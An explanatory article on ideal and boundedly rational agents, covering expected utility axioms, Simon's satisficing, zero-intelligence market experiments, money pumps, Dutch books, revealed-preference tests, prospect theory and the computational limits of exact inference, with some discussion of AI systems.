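# Ideal and bounded rationality as models of artificial decision-makers

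## What are an ideal agent and a boundedly rational agent?

The ideal agent and the boundedly rational agent are two models of a decision-maker, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program. An ideal agent has consistent preferences and beliefs, and it computes the best option without using any time or computing power. A boundedly rational agent decides well, or well enough, with limited time, memory, information and computing power. Economists have worked with versions of the ideal agent since the nineteenth century, philosophers use it to study what a chooser must do to be consistent, and many AI researchers have aimed to build one. The boundedly rational agent dates from the 1950s, when the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon looked for a model closer to what people and organisations can manage.

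### Preference, utility and probability

An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first as more worth choosing, but there is disagreement about what such a ranking is. Many economists work with revealed preference, which is inferred from what the agent chooses and not from what it says. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A program that reliably picks one of two options therefore has a preference in the economists' sense, whatever goes on inside it, but has one in the philosophers' sense only if such a judgement explains its choice.

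A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes option A, and u(o) is the utility of o. For example, suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 10 euros on heads and loses 4 on tails. If each euro is worth one unit of utility to the agent, the bet has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3. Refusing it has an expected utility of 0, so an ideal agent takes the bet.

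Utility need not match the amount of money, though. Suppose the 4 euros are the agent's bus fare home, and losing them has a utility of −12. The sum is now ½ × 10 + ½ × (−12) = −1, so an equally ideal agent declines. Daniel Bernoulli made this point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but a pauper cannot, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

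The probabilities can also differ between agents. Decision theorists often read a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident the agent is that something will happen. Someone who suspects that the coin is bent and gives heads only a one-in-four chance has an expected utility of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−4) = −0.5, and should decline the bet even if they can easily afford to lose. At one unit of utility per euro, the bet breaks even at a confidence in heads of 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The formula works equally well with objective chances, such as the known odds of a roulette wheel.

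The agent with spare cash and the agent with only a bus fare both prefer winning to not betting, and not betting to losing, yet they choose differently. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to determine choices under risk. We also need to measure the gaps between outcomes, which we can do with gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If we use 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so one person's utilities cannot simply be added to another's.

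### The four axioms and what they prove

The holiday example takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption follows from simpler conditions on preferences alone. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ∼ B when it is indifferent between them. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The four axioms of rational choice are then:

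- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both). The agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The ranking has no loops.
- **Continuity.** If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Independence.** For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

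Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, but it is far from obvious that a rational person must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against letting two more people live to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a choice, because the agent has to pick something, but if a preference is a judgement, the agent may not have formed one. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who says that no chance of winning ten dollars, however good, could justify a risk of death. The usual reply is that the same person would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

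By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers a lottery with higher expected utility to one with lower. Such an agent chooses *as if* it maximised expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit.

The "as if" matters for machines because a system's choices alone do not show what it computes. The theorem constructs numbers to fit the agent's preferences, but it does not prove that the agent stores those numbers or multiplies anything by a probability. A program that only looked up its answers in a long list could satisfy the axioms on every pair of options in the list. Several philosophers have also pointed out that an agent who fits the expected-utility description fits other descriptions too, including some in which its degrees of belief break the laws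 of probability and it does not maximise expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended their result to agents who have only their own beliefs to go on. He started from an agent's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function, and the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. The probabilities can be inferred from which events the agent would rather bet on.

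All these conditions concern coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's own preferences or probabilities, whatever their content. For example, an agent that consistently preferred misery to comfort could satisfy all of them.

### What Simon put in place of the ideal

To satisfy the axioms in a real decision, an agent needs much more than well-ordered preferences, and most of these further requirements are left unstated. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon examined these hidden assumptions and offered a substitute for each.

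| What the ideal agent has | What Simon proposed instead |
|---|---|
| Every available option in view | A smaller set of options that the agent actually considers, and can widen if nothing in it will do |
| The possible outcomes of every option, with their probabilities | A coarse picture of what leads to what, which the agent refines where it looks promising, usually at some cost |
| One scale that ranks every outcome | Often just "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", and sometimes separate counts, such as the pay, climate and prestige of a job, with no common measure |
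| Free and instant computation | Limits on calculation that belong to the problem itself, as an animal's top speed limits where it can go |

The last row is the most fundamental change, because it makes the agent's computing limits part of the decision problem, rather than only affecting how well the agent solves it. Simon remarked that part of the "environment" may lie inside the organism's own skin. The agent then has to plan around how much it can compute, as it does around facts about the outside world.

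Simon gave a rough idea of how much this can save. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon took two such positions and looked for a move that led to a clearly won position. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. Two positions that he analysed himself illustrate the idea but hardly test it, and Simon was open about how casual his evidence was. He was firmer in saying that he knew of no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity do, or even can, carry out the calculations that the classical theory describes.

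He wanted a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the term "bounded rationality" to two years later, in 1957. Some of the bounds on human beings are tight. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites later work that puts the figure as low as four.

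### Irrationality, selfishness and ignorance

*Bounded Rationality*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe, describes bounded rationality as "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality". People often mistakenly use "boundedly rational" as a polite word for irrational. A doctor who treats a feverish patient before all the test results are in may be doing the best anyone could in the time available. If the doctor has the results, understands them and ignores them out of irritation, that is a different sort of mistake, which no shortage of time or memory explains. Both cases may look the same to an observer, who would have to know the agent's limits to tell them apart.

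Both ideal and bounded agents can be selfish or generous. People sometimes confuse rationality with selfishness, partly because John Stuart Mill's original "economic man", from 1844, was self-interested. The modern theory dropped that requirement. Expected utility theory allows an ideal agent to prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or to prefer dying so that its child can live, as long as its preferences are consistent.

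Limited information is one of the bounds on a boundedly rational agent, but an ideal agent can lack information too. For example, it may not know how a coin will land. It must, however, see everything that follows from what it does know. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and no real agent has it. In chess, for example, both players know the rules and can see the whole board, and in principle every position is already won, lost or drawn. The players still often cannot tell which. They would need more computation to find out, because they already have all the relevant information.

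### Describing, recommending and setting a standard

A theory of rationality can serve three purposes, and many disagreements about ideal and bounded agents come from confusing them. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what agents do. A prescriptive theory recommends what they should do, given their abilities. A normative theory sets the standard for judging the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses arithmetic as an example. Peano's axioms, a short list of principles from which the truths about whole numbers follow, set the standard for a correct sum. But they don't describe how a seven-year-old adds, and they would be poor advice for the child. A good lesson plan has to take account of both the axioms and the child's abilities.

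Expected utility theory has served as a description of how people choose, a standard for how they ought to choose, and advice on how to choose, so an objection to one use may not apply to the others. Experiments in which people violate the axioms count against the theory as a description, but they do not settle whether people ought to obey it. The fact that nobody can carry out the calculation is chiefly an objection to the advice "maximise expected utility", since advice that no one can follow is poor advice. Whether it also counts against the standard is harder to say, and depends on whether a standard can be fair when nobody it applies to can meet it. Simon thought that his models could be used to recommend as well as to describe. He also suggested that they might guide the design of computers, which in 1955 he judged to be geniuses at some components of intelligence and morons at others.

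### The same models in artificial intelligence

Computer scientists adopted both ideas and added their own terms. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of a rational agent. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's influential textbook account, an agent behaves rationally if it acts so as to achieve the best expected outcome, whether or not it got there by correct reasoning. Russell and Norvig use a separate term, calculative rationality, for a program that would eventually return the best choice but might do so too late to be useful. Such a program falls short of the ideal only because its computation takes time and resources.

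Four further terms come up constantly in the study of present-day systems:

- A **language model** is an AI system that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and act through tools.
- An **AI agent** is a system, nowadays often a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a goal through a series of actions and adjusts to their results.
- **Reinforcement learning** is a method of training in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more.
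- **Reasoning before answering** is the practice of having a language model generate intermediate steps before its final answer, which spends more computation on a question in the hope of a better result.

The training methods make it harder to judge whether such a system is rational. In reinforcement learning, the reward looks a little like a utility, but it is a signal that developers use to shape the system, and the resulting system may or may not have preferences that match it. The gap can be even wider with language models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that these models have appeared irrational in tests because researchers grade them by measures that differ from their training goals, not because they fail at those goals. A model that has learned to predict what people write may accurately reproduce a common human error, which is successful text prediction but may violate the four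 axioms. If the model is helping someone choose a medical treatment, the axioms are probably closer to what that person cares about than accurate text prediction is.

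## Why do economics and decision theory use an agent that nobody matches?

Economists and decision theorists know that no person satisfies the four axioms in every choice. They still use the ideal agent for three main reasons. They argue that it predicts how markets behave even if it misdescribes the people in them, that people can use it to see which combinations of choices are bound to leave them worse off, and that researchers can use it as a fixed standard for measuring how consistent someone is. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

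### Prediction: agents who choose "as if" they were ideal

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for using the ideal agent to predict behaviour. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly and solves the equations instantly. The player does none of this, but he would not be an expert unless his shots came out roughly as the equations require. Friedman thought firms were similar. An owner may set prices by habit, but firms whose prices are far from the most profitable ones tend to lose money and close, so the firms that survive look as if they had maximised their profits. He concluded that economists should judge the theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions.

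Bankruptcy can remove badly run firms, but it rarely removes shoppers who buy the wrong things. The economist Gary Becker offered a different argument for consumers in 1962. Suppose a shopper divides 10 euros at random between apples and everything else. If an apple costs 1 euro, the shopper buys between 0 and 10 apples, and 5 on average. If the price rises to 2 euros, the shopper can buy at most 5, and the average falls to 2.5. Demand falls as the price rises, as textbooks predict, because the same budget buys fewer apples, even though the shopper has no preferences.

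Becker's result makes the prediction safer, but it removes a reason to believe in the ideal agent. If random shoppers and ideal shoppers produce similar demand curves, a demand curve cannot show which kind of shopper produced it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) quoted Becker at length to make this point. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro (2011) looked at six experiments that used Becker's random shopper as the rival hypothesis, and judged the "as if" defence weak in several ways. The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different objection, according to an article on Econlib. If every trader simply accepts the going price, nobody is left to move it towards equilibrium, so at least some traders must be acting with a purpose.

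Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much purpose a market needs by replacing human traders with programs that made random offers. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes a market in which a seller whose unit cost 34 dollars would ask for a random price between 34 and 200 dollars, and a buyer would bid a random amount between zero and its value for the good. The strategy took one line of code and involved no memory, learning or attempt to maximise anything. Gode and Sunder also ran programs without this no-loss rule, programs that could sell below cost or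 buy above value.

They measured efficiency, which is the share of the greatest possible total gain from trade that the traders actually achieve. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their results for five markets with different patterns of supply and demand:

| Mean efficiency (%) | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
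| Random programs, losses possible | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random programs, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Human traders | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The programs that could not make a loss did about as well as people, and in the fifth market they did better. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug, but the explanation turned out to be statistical. Buyers who value the good highly tend to make higher random bids, so they usually trade early, and tend to do so with low-cost sellers. As these traders leave, the range of possible prices narrows towards the equilibrium.

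Gode and Sunder credited the market's rules for this, and treated the no-loss rule as a budget constraint imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could impose it. A market can stop a buyer with 100 euros from bidding 120. But if the good is worth only 60 to her, the market cannot stop her from bidding 80, because only she knows what it is worth to her. A program's refusal to bid more than 60 is therefore a small piece of rationality in the trader. This objection seems right, and the table supports it, because efficiency falls as low as 48.8 per cent once the programs can make losses. The experiment supports the more modest claim that, in a double auction, traders who merely avoid losses can be enough for an efficient result.

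Gode and Sunder's claims about prices have held up less well. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the programs' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Even the efficiency figures depend on auction details. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a successful replication, but attributes the result to an assumption about the trading rules that earlier readers had missed.

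An efficient market can also leave some traders with very little, because efficiency measures the total gain and not who receives it. In a 1990 tournament of 30 trading programs, Todd Kaplan's program won by waiting while the others negotiated, then taking the deal once a bid and an asking price were close. When researchers let profitable programs become more common, Kaplan's program did badly once it was in the majority, because too few others were left to negotiate.

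Markets don't reliably filter out people's errors either. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, ran betting markets, auctions and committees in which people could choose how heavily to take part. Some errors shrank a great deal in the combined result, others did not change, and a few grew. Confidence explained much of the difference, with errors shrinking in tasks where the confident people were also the ones who were right.

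Simon replied to Friedman that economists do not have to rely on market totals. "But we do have microscopes," he said in his Nobel lecture, meaning that researchers can watch people and firms decide, second by second if necessary. He added that even the market totals do not favour the ideal agent. For example, the pay of top executives rises with the logarithm of company size. Economists had to make special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed to derive this from profit maximisation, whereas Simon derived it from the single custom that managers earn a fixed multiple of their immediate subordinates' pay.

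The "as if" defence is therefore strongest for total quantities in markets with many traders and strict rules. It is much less useful to someone who relies on a single adviser or program and needs to know what that adviser or program will do in an unfamiliar case.

### Advice: money pumps and Dutch books

Even if people are not ideal agents, perhaps they should try to be more like them. The usual argument is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences or beliefs are inconsistent.

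Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences run in a circle, so they break the axiom of transitivity. Suppose also that the collector will always pay 1 euro to swap a painting for one she prefers. A dealer can then exploit her as follows:

1. She owns A. The dealer offers C for A and 1 euro, and she accepts.
2. The dealer offers B for C and 1 euro, and she accepts.
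3. The dealer offers A for B and 1 euro, and she accepts.

She now owns A again and is 3 euros poorer. The dealer can repeat this as often as he likes, which is why philosophers call it a money pump.

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that the collector may accept the first swap even if she foresees where it leads, provided the dealer is persistent. Suppose that there will be three offers, that the dealer repeats any offer she refuses, and that she plans by working backwards from the end. At the last offer she will accept, whatever she owns, because she prefers the painting on offer. If she still owns A at the second offer, accepting leads to C now and B at the end, while refusing leads to C at the end. She prefers B to C, so she would accept. Refusing the first offer therefore leads eventually to B, while accepting it leads through C and B back to A. She prefers A to B, so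 she accepts, and pays 3 euros to end up where she started. She could avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to it, but she would then be turning down swaps that she prefers at the time.

The argument applies only to preferences an agent holds at the same time. Psychologists have long reported that people make circular choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of these experiments compare choices made at different moments, and the person may have changed their mind in between. Some apparently circular choices are even sensible. An animal trying to gather food as fast as possible can learn from its current options what is likely to turn up next, so its best choices may violate transitivity.

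A Dutch book is the corresponding argument about beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. If it bets according to its beliefs, it will pay 0.60 euros for a ticket that returns 1 euro if it rains, and another 0.60 euros for a ticket that returns 1 euro if it does not. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent pays 1.20 euros, gets back 1 euro, and loses 0.20 euros whatever the weather.

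The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct a Dutch book against an agent's stated probabilities if and only if no proper probability measure fits them (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). The size of the best Dutch book also measures how incoherent the agent is. In the rain example, the agent is certain to lose 0.20 euros on two tickets with a combined stake of 2 euros, or 0.10 for each euro at stake. An agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would have no certain loss.

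An agent can pass this test and still be wrong. One that gives snow in the Sahara tomorrow a probability of 0.99, and no snow 0.01, is coherent but will lose a lot of money if it bets at those probabilities. The test also assumes that the agent values two bets together at the sum of what it would pay for each, and that it must bet at its stated probabilities, whereas a cautious person can avoid most Dutch books by declining to bet.

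A harder problem is that being coherent can take more effort than it is worth. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability assumes logical omniscience, worried about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Real agents face a milder version all the time. Checking every belief against every other takes time and effort, and for many people the losses this prevents would be too small to justify it.

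Money pumps and Dutch books give an agent good reason to repair an inconsistency it has noticed, at least where something of value depends on it. They do not show that the agent should search for every inconsistency or calculate expected utilities before each choice. They also depend on someone being there to exploit the inconsistency, which matters for some AI researchers' argument that competition will push advanced AI systems towards coherence.

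### Measurement: how close to consistent is an agent?

Economists can also measure actual agents against the ideal one. This requires a test that works on a limited number of choices, because economists can never observe an agent choosing between every possible pair of options. Revealed preference theory provides such a test for purchases.

If an agent buys bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, economists call A directly revealed preferred to B. They also extend the relation through chains, so if A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A was not strictly cheaper than B when the agent bought B. An agent that violates GARP has passed over a bundle that it apparently likes at least as much and that would have left it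 with money to spare.

For example, suppose an agent spends an income of 10 on two goods on each of two occasions. When the prices are 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2,4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4,2).

| | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1,2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| At prices (2,1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On each occasion the agent could have bought the other bundle for 8, which was less than it spent. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The agent bought more of whichever good was more expensive. That might make sense for someone who reads a high price as a sign of quality, but it makes no sense for someone with fixed tastes who only wants the goods.

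In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right test. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good and that every purchase maximises within its budget. Andrews gives the condition as a set of inequalities, in which u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two bundles and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers, one for each occasion. In the example they become:

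u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (8 − 10) = −2λ₁

u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 10) = −2λ₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right. This is impossible, so no utility function could explain these purchases. When a set of purchases does pass, no further test on the same data can rule out that the agent was maximising some utility function. Usually many different functions fit.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also devised a score from 0 to 1, which economists now call the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To compute it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion when deciding which other bundles the agent could have afforded, and find the smallest cut that removes the contradictions. The CCEI is the fraction of each budget that remains. Here the unchosen bundle costs 8 out of a budget of 10. If we count only 80 per cent of each budget, the agent could afford that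 bundle with nothing left over, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. A common reading is that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money, although economists dispute it.

The index can also equal 1 when the agent violates GARP. Suppose an agent buys (5,5) for 10 euros at prices (1,1), when (8,2) would have cost the same. It then buys (8,2) for 18 euros at prices (2,1), when (5,5) would have cost 15. This violates GARP, but any cut in the budgets, however small, makes (8,2) unaffordable on the first occasion and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. Some economists therefore prefer an index based on money pumps. In the earlier example, a trader could buy (4,2) for 8 euros at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the second, and do the reverse with (2,4). The trader gains 4 euros out of the 20 that the agent spends, or 20 per cent. This index is positive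 whenever GARP fails, but it can jump when the agent's purchases change slightly.

A high score can also mean that the test was easy. If one budget is much larger than the other, even an agent that chooses at random is unlikely to contradict itself. Researchers therefore need many budgets that cross one another. A test that long is tiring for human participants but easy to run on language models, which researchers have begun to test in the same way.

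### How people compare with the ideal

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) ran such a test on more than a thousand adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The average CCEI was 0.88, which means that removing a typical participant's contradictions required cutting the budgets by about 12 per cent. Scores varied widely, and people with more education and higher incomes tended to be more consistent. Higher scores also went with greater household wealth, even after controlling for income and education. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

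GARP says nothing about the axiom of independence, which people break in a more systematic way. The French economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in 1979. They asked 72 people to make two choices between imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds:

- **First choice.** Either 2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. 82 per cent chose the certain 2,400.
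- **Second choice.** Either a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. 83 per cent chose the chance of 2,500.

Most participants made both of these choices, which no utility function allows. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring the certain 2,400 means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400). Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides shows that 0.34 × u(2,400) must be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). The second choice requires the opposite. The two problems differ only in a 66 per cent chance of 2,400, which both options have in the first problem and neither has in the second. By independence, this difference should not matter.

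Savage himself gave the same pattern of answers when Allais first put such a problem to him. After thinking it over, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Others who think it over keep both answers because they think certainty is worth something in itself.

Kahneman and Tversky built a descriptive alternative called prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from some starting point, usually what they have now, rather than their final wealth. People are also loss averse, so a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. In the 1992 version of the theory, losses counted about 2.25 times as much as gains for the typical participant. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the 1992 estimates for gains, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance gets only about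 91 per cent. This helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets, and why so many in Allais's problem accept lower expected winnings to avoid the last 1 per cent of risk.

Loss aversion is not universal, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which participants' choices showed no loss aversion, for instance when the stakes were small. Even so, departures from the ideal are regular enough for psychologists to model, and psychologists would have had trouble noticing them without the ideal as a baseline.

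### Small worlds

Savage did not think that his theory applied to every decision. He illustrated its limits with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". To follow the first completely, an agent would have to choose a single plan for its whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could plan this way, even for a picnic or a game of chess. He proposed using the theory only in small worlds, simplified problems that an agent can survey in full. The economist Ken Binmore calls a world large if some decisions in it cannot be settled in advance.

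A bet on one spin of a roulette wheel is a small world, because the gambler can list every outcome, its payout and its odds. Choosing a career is a large world, since some of the jobs that will matter do not exist yet. The money pump, the Dutch book and the test for GARP all take place in small worlds, because someone has already fixed the options and the prices. An agent that does perfectly in all three has not shown that it can notice an unlisted option or realise that it has misunderstood the situation.

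Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argued that all AI systems at the time operated in small worlds, because their designers had restricted them to particular tasks and data. That describes a chess program well, but it is less accurate for an AI agent that is given a loosely worded goal and has to work out for itself which files, tools and people are relevant.

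### Machina economicus

Parkes and Wellman (2015) proposed in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* that the ideal agent might describe machines better than it describes people. They described AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic version of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics, and named this version *machina economicus*. They suggested that economists' theories about how to design markets and other institutions might be more useful for artificial agents than for people, because artificial agents would fit the theories' assumptions better.

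Parkes gave an example in Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview about the paper. Economists have shown that institutions can often be designed so that each participant does best by truthfully reporting what it wants. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to it. People often fail to see this and bid too much, but a programmer can instruct a bidding program to report its true value. Online advertising markets, where programs bid on behalf of advertisers, already worked on similar principles when Parkes was speaking.

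A program of this kind still needs information about its owner's preferences. Parkes described systems that would learn these by observing people's everyday choices, a practical use of revealed preference. The method's weakness, as he pointed out, is that it presupposes people choose rationally on their own behalf. If the owner chooses like a typical participant in the Dutch experiment, no single utility function fits the choices exactly, and the program has to select which ones to treat as mistakes.

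Naudé objects that machines are boundedly rational too. They may compute far more than people can, and developers may be able to train some biases out of them, but their information and computing power are still limited. Parkes largely agreed. His example of perfect rationality was a program that had effectively solved a form of poker, but it took decades of research and covered only two-player games with fixed bet sizes. He expected that machines would still fall short of perfect rationality in many complex real settings. When a problem is too hard to solve optimally, he said, economists will need a way to model how the machine departs from the ideal, and they may need separate economic theories for *machina economicus*.

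## Can any physical machine be an ideal agent?

No physical machine can be an ideal agent, except in problems small enough for it to solve completely. Some of the calculations an ideal agent must do would take a computer longer than the age of the universe, and others are impossible in any amount of time. These limits come from logic and mathematics, so they apply to computer chips as well as brains.

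### A bet on a distant digit of π

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π is the simplest example. Suppose a ticket returns 1 euro if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. Most people would value it at about 10 cents, because they have no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a logically omniscient agent already knows it and values the ticket at either 1 euro or nothing. Under Savage's own theory, anyone who gives the 7 a probability of 1/10 is incoherent, however much computation it would take to find the digit.

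Savage asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his guess that any such allowance would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. That year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having concluded B, because inference takes work. Hacking therefore required coherence only across the possibilities a person has not yet ruled out. Before anyone calculates the digit, all ten possibilities are open, so a probability of 1/10 for each is coherent.

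This rule fits the idea behind a Dutch book. A bookmaker can profit from someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 without knowing anything about the weather. To be sure of profiting from someone who gives each possible value of a digit of π a probability of 1/10, the bookmaker would have to know the digit. The customer would lose because the bookmaker had done more calculation, not because the customer was inconsistent. The rule's weakness is that an agent that hardly reasons can satisfy it easily, because such an agent rules out very little.

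In 1983 the statistician I. J. Good offered a different solution, in which an accomplice has computed the digit but will not reveal it. What the accomplice knows is an ordinary fact about a person, so we can be uncertain about it and give each answer a probability of 1/10 without contradicting any theorem. The drawback, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that we are no longer uncertain about the mathematical statement itself. Hacking and Good both make it coherent to be unsure of the digit, but neither explains when it would be worth computing.

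Unlimited time and money would not produce logical omniscience either. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no general procedure can determine, for every statement and set of premises, whether the statement follows.

### What exact beliefs and plans cost

Most decisions do not depend on distant digits of π, but many are still too hard to make perfectly. To update its beliefs exactly, an agent multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by how well that state predicts the new evidence, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, identifies this sum as one of the main computational demands of exact updating. Suppose a program diagnoses faults in a machine with 300 parts, each of which may be working or broken. The sum then covers 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of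 atoms in the observable universe.

Shortcuts exist when each part affects only a few others, but they do not always work. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If no such method exists, as most computer scientists expect, every exact program will be impractically slow on some networks. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even a roughly correct answer is NP-hard. These results describe the worst cases, and many everyday networks are easy to solve.

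Planning is harder still when the agent can see only part of its surroundings, because a full plan has to cover everything the agent might observe. If it can make two observations at each step, a 50-step plan has to cover 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for such an agent over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PSPACE. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the best known methods for the hardest of them can take exponentially long, and most researchers think these are harder than anything in NP.

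If the plan has no fixed end, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no program can determine in every case whether some plan does better than a given level, however long the program runs. But if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, a program can ignore the distant future and get as close to the best plan as its user likes, although the time needed may be enormous.

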